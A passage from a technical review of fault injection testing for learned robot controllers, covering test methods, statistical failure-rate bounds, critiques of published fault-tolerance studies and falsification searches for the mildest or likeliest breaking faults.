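Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that their method cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. For a campaign with 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the total time falls only from 440 to about 203 hours, because the runs themselves still take 200 hours.

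### Simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and physical tests

Those 200 hours are for hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real control computer drives a simulated machine. Testers can also simulate everything or inject faults into a real machine.

| Method | Control computer | Machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | simulated | simulated | can miss timing and hardware effects |
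| Hardware-in-the-loop | real | simulated | runs at the speed of the real computer |
| Physical injection | real | real | slow, costly and possibly dangerous |

Simulation is the only practical choice for very large campaigns. If a run takes a tenth of a second, a computer can finish three million in about three and a half days. The same number would take 68 years on Yuan and Kurdahi's test bench, where they assume each run takes 12 minutes.

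A hardware-in-the-loop test bench shows what happens when the real computer is late or overloaded, which a simulation may leave out. Abboush and colleagues connect a real car control unit to a simulated car and alter the signals between them, so they don't have to change the software under test. But if the motor is part of the simulation, a weak motor is represented by a formula, and the test doesn't check whether that formula describes a real worn motor. It only checks how the computer handles the modelled fault.

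Physical injection removes this gap. Engineers can unplug a motor, jam a joint or reduce the power supply, and the test then includes the friction, heat and flexing that the equations leave out. These tests need a working prototype, which the fault may destroy, so there are usually too few runs to estimate a small failure rate. Engineers can still use the runs to check the simulation. If a jammed joint makes the real robot fall in two seconds and the simulated one in five, there is little reason to trust the simulation's counts.

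### Faults in the computer

Much of the fault injection literature deals with faults in the computer rather than the actuator, such as bit flips, which change a single 0 or 1 in a processor or memory. In this literature, a "stuck" bit is fixed at 0 or 1, whereas a stuck actuator stays at one position or force. Skoglund and colleagues, for example, fixed single bits in the inputs of a neural network that estimates battery charge.

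Unlike an actuator fault, which changes what happens to a correct command, a computer fault can change the command itself. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, disturbed the power supply and clock of a chip running a learned policy, and could make it select a different action. They also stored three copies of the policy's table and used majority voting, which corrects an error in one copy. Voting would not help with a dead motor, because all three copies would give the same command, which the motor can't carry out.

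The two kinds of fault can have the same effect on the machine. If a disturbance stops the chip, no new commands arrive, so tests with dropped commands cover this case.

### What a clean campaign proves

Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of runs. The probability that n independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, n runs would all pass less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

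| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 1,000 runs gives 0.47%.

The runs have to be independent. Repeating a run with the same fault, seed and deterministic policy gives the same result, so 1,000 copies count as one run, for which the bound is 95%. Runs that share a starting state or a task are also dependent, though less strongly. Tian and colleagues therefore group their runs by task, policy and repetition, and treat each group as a single unit when they calculate uncertainty.

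Testers must also choose runs without seeking or avoiding failures. A search that steers towards dangerous faults is better at finding failures, but the formula doesn't apply to its counts. If engineers retrain a policy on the failed runs, they need fresh runs to estimate its new failure rate.

### An average over starts and faults

The bound applies to the average over the starting states and faults that the testers sampled. Suppose they spread 1,000 runs evenly over ten actuators and see no failures. The bound is 0.3% for a randomly chosen actuator, but each actuator has only 100 runs, so its own bound is 3%. If a fault in one actuator led to failure 2% of the time, the testers would still have a 13% chance of seeing no failures in its 100 runs.

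The mix of faults matters just as much when there are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs with a weak motor and 20% of runs with a stuck one. A campaign with equal numbers of both gives a failure rate of 10.5%. If 95% of the faults in service are weak motors and the rest are stuck ones, the failure rate after a real fault is about 2%. Marquis and Farhood chose actuators with equal probability, which is sensible for comparing policies but doesn't show how often faults would lead to failure in service. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) use the term "fault representativeness" for how plausible the injected faults are compared with real ones.

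A clean campaign also doesn't prove that every starting state is safe. One cart-pole policy from König and colleagues failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, even without faults. It would have about a 70% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. The resulting bound of one in a million on its failure probability would be correct, but the policy would still always fail from some starts. MOSAIC's bounds, by contrast, hold for the worst starting state in a box.

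The count from a campaign estimates the probability of failure given that a fault occurs. Arlat and colleagues stress that engineers have to combine this probability with the rate at which faults occur. If a motor develops a fault once in 10,000 hours, and at most 1% of faults lead to failure, motor faults cause at most one failure per million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of faults lead to failure takes 299 runs without a failure, rather than three million.

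This calculation leaves out failures that occur without a fault, and assumes that no second fault occurs before the first is repaired. It also depends on the assumed fault rate. If the motor develops a fault every 1,000 hours instead, the limit becomes ten failures per million hours, and injecting more faults would not reveal the error.

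## What happened when faults were injected into trained policies?

Researchers who inject faults into learned policies usually report the average reward or the share of completed tasks, and rarely count how often the machine reached an unsafe state. A safety engineer has to work that out from the reported numbers. This is sometimes possible, and the answer can differ from the study's main conclusion.

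### A disturbed motor on the cart-pole

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) tests cart-pole policies under disturbances after training them without any. It compares four training methods. PPO and SAC are widely used general-purpose methods. RARL and RAP aim for robustness by training the policy against one adversary (RARL) or several (RAP) that learn to disturb it.

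The researchers added a signal to the policy's observations, to the force on the cart, or to the top of the pole. The signal was random noise, a constant push, a two-step pulse, or one of two repeating waves. On the cart, it acts as a bias that can vary over time. Each result is an average over 25 episodes of up to 250 steps, all from the same starting state. If the policy is deterministic, 25 episodes with the same constant push are identical.

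Glossop and colleagues concluded that the policies performed better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or outside forces. PPO, for example, kept a nearly ideal score when a constant force of up to 5 newtons was added to its actions. But the action disturbances are in newtons and the observation disturbances are in metres and radians, so it's unclear which were larger. The result also depends on the shape of the signal. A strong two-step pulse in the action force made the policies lose control of the pole, while a pulse in the observations had little effect even at very high values.

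The score also fails to penalize episodes for ending early. Each step scores between 0 and 1, depending on how close the system is to its target, and the researchers average this over only the steps that the episode lasted. An episode that ends in a fall after 50 steps loses nothing for the 200 steps it missed. When the researchers replayed the sawtooth wave runs, they noticed that RARL and RAP failed more often than PPO and SAC, but they didn't report failure rates.

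RARL and RAP didn't consistently help. RAP did best against random noise in the force, but PPO did best overall against constant pushes and sawtooth waves. Training PPO and RAP with random noise in the force didn't help either, and at some high noise levels their scores dropped sharply.

Domain randomisation, which varies the plant during training, worked better on the cart-pole. The researchers varied the pole length, pole mass and cart mass while training PPO. With the widest variation, PPO's average error under combined observation and action noise fell from 2.53 to 0.35, even though it was trained without such noise. Most of this advantage disappeared on a simulated quadrotor.

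### Weak and overpowered joints on walking robots

Later studies tested larger machines and found less robustness to disturbed actions. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) compared three offline reinforcement learning methods with three online ones on three simulated walking robots. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset of earlier runs, while online methods learn by trial and error.

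The fault they inject multiplies each joint's torque by a factor that stays constant for the whole episode. The factor lies between 0.7 and 1.3 for the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots and between 0.5 and 1.5 for the Ant robot. A factor below 1 represents a loss of effectiveness, while a factor above 1 represents a motor that delivers more torque than the policy commands.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in each condition. In the random condition, they drew new factors for every trial. In the worst-case condition, they used a search algorithm to find factors that gave a very low reward. The table shows the average reward over the three methods of each kind.

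| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper (one leg) | online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant (four legs) | offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant (four legs) | online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

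Ayabe and colleagues concluded that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones. That holds for HalfCheetah and Ant, but the Hopper results suggest that online training was no safer there. Hopper earns about 1 point for every step that it stays up, plus its forward speed, so it would score about 1,000 or more if it stayed up for all 1,000 steps without moving backwards. Under the worst faults, the six methods averaged between 282 and 487, and the scores varied little between trials, so Hopper must have fallen in almost every trial, whichever method had trained it.

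The average score for Hopper under random faults also doesn't show that some runs ended in falls. The offline method TD3+BC scored 3,597 without a fault, with a standard deviation of only 93. With random faults, the average dropped to 2,027 and the standard deviation rose to 1,394. Many runs going well and many others ending in an early fall would produce this pattern.

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the weakness of offline policies to datasets that cover too few situations. They tested this by training on data with more varied states and actions, collected from a less skilled policy. For HalfCheetah, the worst-case reward rose from 595 to 3,281, but the reward without a fault fell from 10,814 to 5,536. The improvement may come from the wider coverage, or from the slower gait if faults disrupt slow walking less. The online HalfCheetah policies were also slower than the offline ones trained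 on expert data, and they also performed better under the worst faults.

The researchers also tried adding faults to the training data. Random faults made little difference, but worst-case faults ruined the policies, and HalfCheetah's reward without a fault dropped to 857. This happened because the researchers changed the recorded actions but kept the original rewards and next states. The data therefore paired each altered action with the original action's outcome, so a policy couldn't learn from it what a faulty motor does.

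### Learning again after the fault

A policy can also keep learning after a fault occurs. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on healthy simulated robots, introduced a fault and then resumed training. They ran each experiment with 30 random seeds and measured the average return over ten test episodes at regular intervals.

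The study covers six faults. On Ant, the researchers restricted the movement of a hip or an ankle joint, or broke the lower part of a leg in one of two ways. On a robot arm, they froze a position sensor or made the elbow slip, so that it moved 0.05 radians further than commanded. Only the slipping elbow is an actuator fault, although the restricted joints are close to one.

PPO adapted fastest on Ant when it kept what it had learned on the healthy robot. Depending on the fault, its average return was 934 to 2,919 immediately afterward and 3,006 to 4,681 after 300,000 more steps. SAC usually did better on Ant when it discarded everything and started again. Schoepp and colleagues suggest that SAC may have learned to rely on actions that no longer suited the damaged robot.

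The minutes reported for adaptation appear to be computing time. One step of the simulated Ant represents 0.05 seconds, so 300,000 steps would take a single real robot more than four hours.

The robot might also fall or damage itself while it relearns, because reinforcement learning involves trying out actions. The study didn't count falls or damage, and Schoepp and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may not guarantee safety during or after adaptation. Retraining changes the network's weights, so a proof for the original policy would no longer apply.

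### Training with broken joints

Engineers can avoid retraining on a damaged machine by including faults in the original training. In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this for D'Claw, a three-fingered hand that turns a valve, and D'Kitty, a four-legged robot that walks to a target. A damaged joint was stuck at a random angle, and its position sensor always returned 0. The researchers excluded angles that would make the task impossible.

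The method repeatedly searches for the joints whose loss hurts the current policy most and trains the policy with those joints broken. The policy always receives a correct list of the broken joints. Without this list, training failed to produce a successful policy.

The researchers tested every pair of broken joints ten times. On D'Claw, the new method coped with most pairs, both in simulation and on the real hand, while ordinary SAC mostly failed. The new method also did better than SAC on D'Kitty, which they tested only in simulation, but the task was harder because the robot still needed its damaged legs for balance. Ten runs are too few to establish a low failure rate for any one pair.

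The training may also have helped against a different fault. The researchers added random noise to every command on the real D'Claw and ran each policy 30 times. The fault-trained policy succeeded in 23 runs and ordinary SAC in three. However, SAC couldn't turn the real valve in an earlier test even with healthy joints, so the fault-trained policy may have done better mainly because it transferred better from simulation to the real hand.

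In *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Pham, Aikins and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a policy to open a drawer with a simulated seven-joint Franka arm. A joint could be broken during training, but the policy did not receive a list of broken joints. The researchers then tested the policy on faults from training and on new ones.

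| Condition | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98% | 3.54 s |
| Joint permanently broken | 96% | 4.62 s |
| Joint works intermittently | 96% | 3.77 s |
| Joint works only in the first half | 96% | 4.11 s |
| Joint works only in the second half | 82% | 8.02 s |

Pham and colleagues report an average success rate of 93.6%, but this includes the runs without a fault. The average over the four faults alone is 92.5%. They don't state the number of test runs. All five rates are consistent with 50 runs per condition, and if that was the number, the difference between 98% and 96% is a single run.

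The policy succeeded in 96% of runs when a joint stopped working halfway through the test, a fault it had not trained on. This may not show good generalisation, because the fault may often have come too late to matter. The longest average time is 8.02 seconds, so the halfway point must be at least 4 seconds in. A healthy arm opens the drawer in 3.54 seconds on average, so many runs were probably over before the joint stopped.

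The test in which a joint starts working halfway through a run is more informative. Pham and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the joint not working at the start, but a permanently broken joint doesn't work at the start either, and the arm still succeeded in 96% of those runs. The difficulty may instead come from the joint's recovery, which suddenly changes how the arm responds to commands and could disrupt a policy as much as a fault does.

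The study compares the policy with a conventional method that calculates joint angles from the arm's geometry, and that method failed when one joint was fixed. The study doesn't include a PPO policy trained without faults, so it can't show how much of the success rate comes from training with faults.

### Faulty thrusters under water

Fault-tolerant controllers are useful on underwater vehicles because a crew often can't reach the vehicle when a thruster stops. Masti, Grande and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 205 missions, 11 of which ended early because of actuator faults. Only one fault occurred at a time, which supports the common practice of testing single faults on these vehicles.

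In *DRL-Based Thruster Fault Recovery for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Lagattu, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to control a simulated vehicle directly. The network handled partial and total thruster faults better than a standard controller did.

The group later gave the network a smaller role. A conventional controller, derived from a linear model of the BlueROV2 Heavy, steers the vehicle along a straight line with four horizontal thrusters. If the vehicle strays too far from its path, the network changes how the controller divides the work among the thrusters. This doesn't require identifying the faulty thruster. Engineers can check the stability of the linear model for any fixed division of work, but this check doesn't cover a network that keeps changing the division.

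The researchers trained the network with one thruster at 0% or 10% of its normal effectiveness, then tested it at every level from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The new faults were therefore all milder than those in training. Handling them is useful, but easier than handling a different type of fault, such as a thruster stuck at full power. The researchers measured how far the vehicle strayed from its path and heading. On the real vehicle, the combined controller had a much lower path error than the conventional controller alone and did better than a conventional adaptive controller.

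*Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) reports tests in which U-CAT, a real turtle-shaped robot, had to surface despite actuator failures. The learned policy succeeded in 85.7% of the tests and a baseline controller in 57.1%. These percentages match six and four successes in seven runs. If each controller had seven runs, two controllers that each succeed 71% of the time would differ by at least this much in about 37% of such comparisons.

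### ARCUS-H and its composite score

Zinebi's *ARCUS-H* tests policies on a much larger scale. The latest release covers 51 combinations of task and training method, each with ten random seeds and eight kinds of stress, totaling 979,200 episodes. Two of the original stresses affect the actuator side of the loop. One reduces the policy's control authority, and the other makes its actions execute unreliably.

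In Zinebi's first *ARCUS-H* post, each test has 40 episodes before the stress, 40 during and 40 after. If the latest release uses the same division, only about 326,000 of its episodes took place under stress, and only some of those involved actuator stresses.

ARCUS-H combines five measurements into one stability score:

- competence, or how well the policy performs the task
- policy consistency
- temporal stability
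- observation reliability
- action entropy divergence, which concerns changes in how varied the policy's actions are

The program uses the scores from before the stress to set a threshold for each test. A policy "collapses" if its score falls below this threshold. The intended false alarm rate is 5%, but the latest release reports about 6.1%.

Zinebi finds that reward in normal conditions explains only 5.7% of the variation in stability. An *ARCUS-H* post gives this figure as both 3.7% and 5.7%, but only the second fits the reported correlation of 0.24, whose square is about 0.058. The post gives a confidence interval of 0.111 to 0.354 for the correlation, so the share could be from about 1% to 13%. The figure also combines actuator stresses with sensor noise and corrupted rewards, so the share for actuator faults alone could differ.

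A policy's score can collapse without the policy failing. To compensate for a weak joint, a policy may have to use the other joints differently, which could lower a score that rewards consistency. A policy could also keep behaving as before and drive the machine into an unsafe state. The five separate measurements help explain why a score fell, but to measure safety, the test would also need a list of unsafe states.

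### What the tests measured

None of these studies reports how often the machine entered a defined unsafe state.

| Test | Number of runs | Main measure | What it reveals about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with added force | 25 per setting | closeness to target | little, as early falls shorten the average |
| Walking robots with altered torque | 1,000 per condition | reward | falls can be inferred for Hopper |
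| Relearning after a fault | 30 seeds, ten episodes per evaluation | reward | little |
| D'Claw and D'Kitty | 10 per pair of joints | task success | some falls count as unsuccessful runs |
| Franka arm | not stated | task success and time | little |
| BlueROV2 in simulation | 11 levels for each of 4 thrusters | path and heading error | large errors may indicate danger |
| ARCUS-H | 979,200 episodes | composite score | little |

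Task success is a closer measure of safety than reward is, but the two don't always match. An arm that stops harmlessly in front of the drawer counts as a failure, and one that hits something on the way but still opens the drawer counts as a success. In tests by Tian and colleagues, robots also completed some tasks after breaking a safety rule.

Reward can even rank policies in the wrong order. The Ant task rewards forward movement and penalizes torque, so a robot that falls over at once and ends its episode scores close to zero. That is a better score than the offline policies got under the worst faults. Their average of −1,280 must come from long episodes of wasted effort or backward movement.

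### Why the findings conflict

Glossop and colleagues found policies fairly robust to disturbed actions, while Ayabe and colleagues found them vulnerable. The two groups used different measures, but the results for the walking robots show that the size of the fault, how it was chosen and the task also have large effects.

Ayabe and colleagues tested the same offline Ant policies with two fault ranges and found that larger faults lowered the worst-case reward. It averaged 1,689 when each joint's torque could change by up to 30%, and −1,280 when the torque could change by up to 50%.

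The way researchers choose faults can also change which training method performs better. With random faults, the offline HalfCheetah policies earned more reward than the online ones (7,756 versus 5,997), but with the worst faults they earned far less (595 versus 4,180).

The effect of a fault also depends on the task. With random changes of up to 30%, PPO lost about 4% of its reward on HalfCheetah and 42% on Hopper. Hopper has one leg, so a small error in torque can topple it, whereas HalfCheetah has two legs spread along its body and may only slow down. On the cart-pole, the added force left the single motor fully working, so the policy could counteract it as long as the motor had force to spare.

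Results also differ on whether training with faults helps. It didn't help when Glossop and colleagues added random noise to the force on the cart, because the noise changed at every step and averaged out to zero, leaving no pattern for a policy to learn to counteract. It didn't help offline policies either, because the altered data contained the wrong outcomes. It did help with D'Claw, where a broken joint stayed broken, the simulator generated the resulting outcomes, and the policy had information about which joints were broken.

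The Franka arm's policy had no such list, but it observed every joint's angle and velocity, which may have been enough for it to respond to a joint that didn't move. A weak motor is harder to recognise without a record of recent commands, because a joint can move slowly for many other reasons.

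## How can one search for the mildest or likeliest fault that breaks a controller?

Random fault injection rarely finds failures that occur only when several things go wrong together. Suppose a robot with eight joints falls only if every joint's torque is in the most harmful quarter of its range. A random fault meets this condition with probability (1/4)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000, so 1,000 runs have roughly a 1.5% chance of including such a fault. Falsification uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next fault. Engineers can use it to search for the mildest, most damaging or most likely fault that causes a failure.

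A good search tool can find a violation in far fewer simulations than random sampling, even on a simple task. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each test sets seven throttle positions and three brake positions, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, just within the limit. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2. A violation therefore needs several extreme settings at once, and random sampling found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best search tool in the 2025 ARCH-COMP falsification category needed an average of 4.8 simulations to find one.

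### A score for near misses

A search needs a measure of which of two safe runs came closer to failing. Reward often doesn't show this. On the cart-pole, every run that lasts 500 steps earns the same reward, whether the pole barely moved or almost fell.

Most falsification tools instead use the robustness value of a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements about how quantities change over time. The value is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. The main rules are:

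- The condition |θ| ≤ 12 has the value 12 − |θ| at each moment.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign.

The value of "the pole always stays within 12 degrees" is therefore the minimum of 12 − |θ| over the run. Here it is for three runs with three measurements each:

| Run | Angles (degrees) | Margins | Robustness value |
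|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −4, 2 | 9, 8, 10 | 8 |
| B | 3, −10, 7 | 9, 2, 5 | 2 |
| C | 4, 9, 13 | 8, 3, −1 | −1 |

Runs A and B are both safe, but B came much closer to the limit, so a search would try more faults like the one in B. Run C is a counterexample.

When a requirement combines several quantities, their units can distort the score. If the pole is 2 degrees from its 12-degree limit and the cart is 0.5 units from its 2.4-unit limit, the cart's margin is the smaller number. But the pole is closer to failing, because its margin is 17% of its limit, compared with 21% for the cart. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the distortion.

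Falsification then means minimising the robustness value over the starting states and faults that the requirement covers. The minimum and maximum operations make the value change abruptly, so most tools use methods that need no derivatives. These methods simulate one test and use its robustness value to choose the next.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, propose the tests. Its prompt contained the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of up to ten recent simulations. When the prompt used names such as "throttle" and "speed", the model's first simulation made the car exceed its speed limit in all ten attempts. The model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements.

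### The smallest deviation that causes a failure

In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) look for the mildest change to a machine that makes its controller fail. They describe the machine by a list of parameters δ, such as the force of a motor, with normal values δ₀. A controller tolerates δ if every possible run with those parameters satisfies the STL requirement, and its tolerance is the set of all such δ.

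Computing this set exactly is intractable for a neural network and a simulator whose equations are unknown, and the set can have any shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore solve a narrower problem:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0,

where Γ(δ) is the lowest robustness value of any run with parameters δ. They argue that small deviations are the likeliest in practice, so engineers should deal with them first.

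The one-variable plant from earlier, x′ = (1.2 − 0.5λ)x, shows why this takes two levels of search. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and has to stay within 1.5 of zero for ten steps, with a constant λ. At λ = 0.3, x grows by a factor of 1.63, so the run fails only if x starts more than 0.92 from zero. About 92% of random starts would miss the failure. The upper level of the search therefore picks a value of λ, and the lower level looks for the starting state that does worst with it. In this example, failures begin when λ drops below about 0.317, and just below that value only the most extreme starts fail.

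Zhang and colleagues used CMA-ES at both levels. This method samples a group of candidates, then shifts and reshapes its sampling towards the best ones. The upper level could try 100 deviations per run, with 100 simulations for each. The baseline was a one-level search with the same budget of 10,000 simulations. It used existing falsification tools and added the size of the deviation to the robustness value.

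Adding a deviation's size to its robustness value can steer the search away from mild faults. A deviation of size 0.2 with a robustness value of −0.01 scores 0.19, while one of size 0.5 with a value of −0.6 scores −0.1. Both cause a failure, but the search ranks the second deviation higher because its score is lower, even though the first is much milder.

A third version also compares the worst run under each deviation with the worst run of the normal machine. In one car task, two deviations of similar size had robustness values of 0.130 and 0.125, too close to help the search much in choosing between them. But their similarities to the normal run were 0.900 and 0.995, so the first had changed the car's behaviour more and was the more promising direction to search. The table shows the smallest failing deviation from three runs of each method, on a normalised scale.

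| System | One level | Two levels | Two levels with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car on a straight track | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-level search found milder failures than the baseline in every comparison, though the difference was tiny for the water tank. The similarity measure helped on four systems and hurt on two.

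Only some of these deviations are actuator faults. Both car tasks vary multipliers on speed and steering, which act like a constant loss (or gain) of effectiveness. The cart-pole's pushing force is another example, and the water tank's flow rates could represent worn pumps or valves. The others include the masses and length of the cart-pole, wind and gravity for the lander, and the behaviour of the car ahead. A search over force alone would show how weak the cart-pole's motor can become before the controller fails, but this search also varies mass and length, so its result of 0.256 doesn't show that.

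Finding a deviation of size 0.156 that makes the controller fail proves that it doesn't tolerate all deviations up to that size, but smaller ones may also break it. The mildest fault that breaks the controller also isn't necessarily the most likely one. For example, a motor with a loose connector may be more likely to lose all its force than to lose 15% of it.

### The most damaging torques

In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) fix the maximum size of the fault and search for the most damaging fault within that limit. They multiply the torque of each joint i by 1 + δᵢ, where δᵢ lies between −ε and ε and stays constant during the run. The search minimises the average reward over 100 simulated walks. Ayabe and colleagues later used the same kind of fault to test offline learning.

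Of three search methods, differential evolution worked best on the four-legged Ant robot. It starts with 120 random faults, each a list of eight numbers. To create a candidate, it takes the most damaging fault so far, adds a scaled difference between two others, and mixes the result with an existing fault. The candidate replaces that existing fault if the robot earns the same reward or less under the candidate. One round takes at least 12,000 simulated walks.

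Ant's reward dropped sharply once torques could change by 30% or more. With changes of up to 50%, the worst fault strongly affected three legs but barely affected the fourth, which unbalanced the robot. The search concentrated on the hip and ankle of the leg that Ant relies on most. It increased their torque, which pushed the robot upward and tended to make it fall. A worn motor can't produce extra torque, so a search for faults caused by wear should be restricted to factors below 1.

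The two-legged Humanoid kept its reward at every fault size up to 50%. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it fell so often during training that it learned to avoid falling. But Humanoid has 17 joints, and differential evolution did no better than random search on it, so the search may have missed a damaging combination.

Minimising reward is also an indirect way to find falls. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, a 2024 study of learned controllers for four-legged robots, used a learned policy as the attacker. When the attacker's reward was the negative of the robot's, it never learned to make the robot fall. It succeeded when its reward included a term for whether the robot was still upright, and failed when that term was removed. The study also found that no single kind of disturbance could topple one controller within the set limits, but any combination of two kinds could.

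Otomo and colleagues consider only constant faults, so their search can't vary the timing. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker that disturbs both the observations and the actuator commands of a humanoid. The attacker can act in only a limited number of steps, so it has to learn when a disturbance does the most harm. A similar search could look for the worst moment for an intermittent actuator fault.

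### The likeliest failures

Suppose a motor misses each of three commands independently with probability 0.1, and the machine fails if it misses two in a row. Three patterns lead to failure:

| Missed commands | Probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.009 | 47% |
| Second and third | 0.009 | 47% |
| All three | 0.001 | 5% |

The last column shows how the failing runs are distributed across the fault patterns. A search for the most damaging pattern would return the one in the last row, although it accounts for only one in 19 failures.

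Longer runs have too many possible patterns to list, so *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) draws samples from this distribution instead. One test uses a pendulum controlled by a neural network policy trained with PPO. The motor can apply up to 2 newton-metres, and a random torque, typically about 0.1 newton-metres, disturbs the pendulum at each of 50 steps. The run fails if the pendulum leans 0.5 radians (29 degrees), because gravity then overpowers the motor. The paper treats the torque as an outside disturbance, but mathematically it works like an actuator bias that changes at every step.

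The sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, starts with a sequence of disturbances and simulates the resulting run. It then calculates how a small change in each disturbance would affect the sequence's probability and the run's distance from failure. It uses these derivatives, along with some randomness, to choose the next sequence. A safe run gets a penalty that grows with its distance from failure, so the derivatives can steer the sampler toward failures before it has found any.

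Of the sampler's 10,000 samples, 98% were failures, compared with 0.3% in plain simulation. The pendulum's actual failure rate is about 0.3%, and the 98% only measures how well the sampler finds failures. The sampler took 22 minutes to produce about 9,800 failures, while plain simulation took two minutes to produce about 30. The samples included falls in both directions, and those in one direction were typically much less likely than those in the other.

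However, the sampler may have returned failures in the wrong proportions. Plain simulation produces failures in the right proportions, and their average log-likelihood was −18.4. The sampler's average was −24.7, which suggests that it returned too many unlikely failures, possibly because Delecki and colleagues combined ten separate chains of 1,000 samples each. A chain that gets stuck among unlikely failures still contributes a tenth of the total.

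The method also needs a simulator and a policy with useful derivatives. A cart-pole policy that switches between full left and full right lacks these, because a small change in the state usually leaves the command unchanged. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) avoids this requirement by training a generative model to produce disturbances for a given robustness value, then gradually shifting the model towards disturbances that cause failures.

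### Testing policies that rarely fail

Most searches for failures in well-trained policies vary the starting conditions rather than the actuators, but they also have to find rare failures. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) selected policies that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests. Their method, PRT, doesn't use reward. Engineers first name the hardest value of each setting, such as a cart that starts far from the centre. PRT begins testing near those values, then places new tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones.

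The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that looks for failures by repeatedly altering test inputs. It uses reward to guide the search.

| Task | PRT | Random | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz did far worse than random testing on the cart-pole, where all safe runs earn the same reward. It found failures quickly in the mountain car task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, because runs similar to the failing ones also earned low rewards. PRT was slower there because the engineers' guess about the hardest starting position was slightly off.

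For actuator faults, PRT would start with the most severe fault in every actuator. The Ant fault that spared one leg shows that this may not be the worst combination, so the later tests that fill the gaps would matter too.

MDPFuzz looks much better in Kang, You and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which compares five fuzzers with random testing. In 12 hours on a two-legged walking task, MDPFuzz found 11,945 distinct crashes, random testing 8,026, and the slowest fuzzer 97. Lin and colleagues count tests until the first failure, while Kang and colleagues count all crashes found in a fixed time, which favours fast programs and those that find many similar crashes. Kang and colleagues also used a newer version of MDPFuzz and didn't test the cart-pole.

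A fuzzer that finds many crashes may be finding only a few kinds. In a driving simulator, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. Different fuzzers also rarely found crashes from the same initial test cases, so running several can find crashes that one alone would miss. Retraining a controller on one fuzzer's crashes can make other crashes more common. After Kang and colleagues retrained the walking policy on crashes from a fuzzer called QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes but MDPFuzz found 31% more.

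Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same test. A similar check would be useful for actuator faults, because some faults would make any controller fail. However, the check can wrongly discard a test that both policies fail but a better one would pass. Engineers also still need to know about faults that no controller can handle.

*DreamTest* (2026) trains a model on the training log to predict which tests will fail, and starts its search from failures recorded in that log. The policy may have since learned to handle some of those tests, and the search may repeat others, so DreamTest reruns every test with the final policy and counts only new failures.

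### When the search finds nothing

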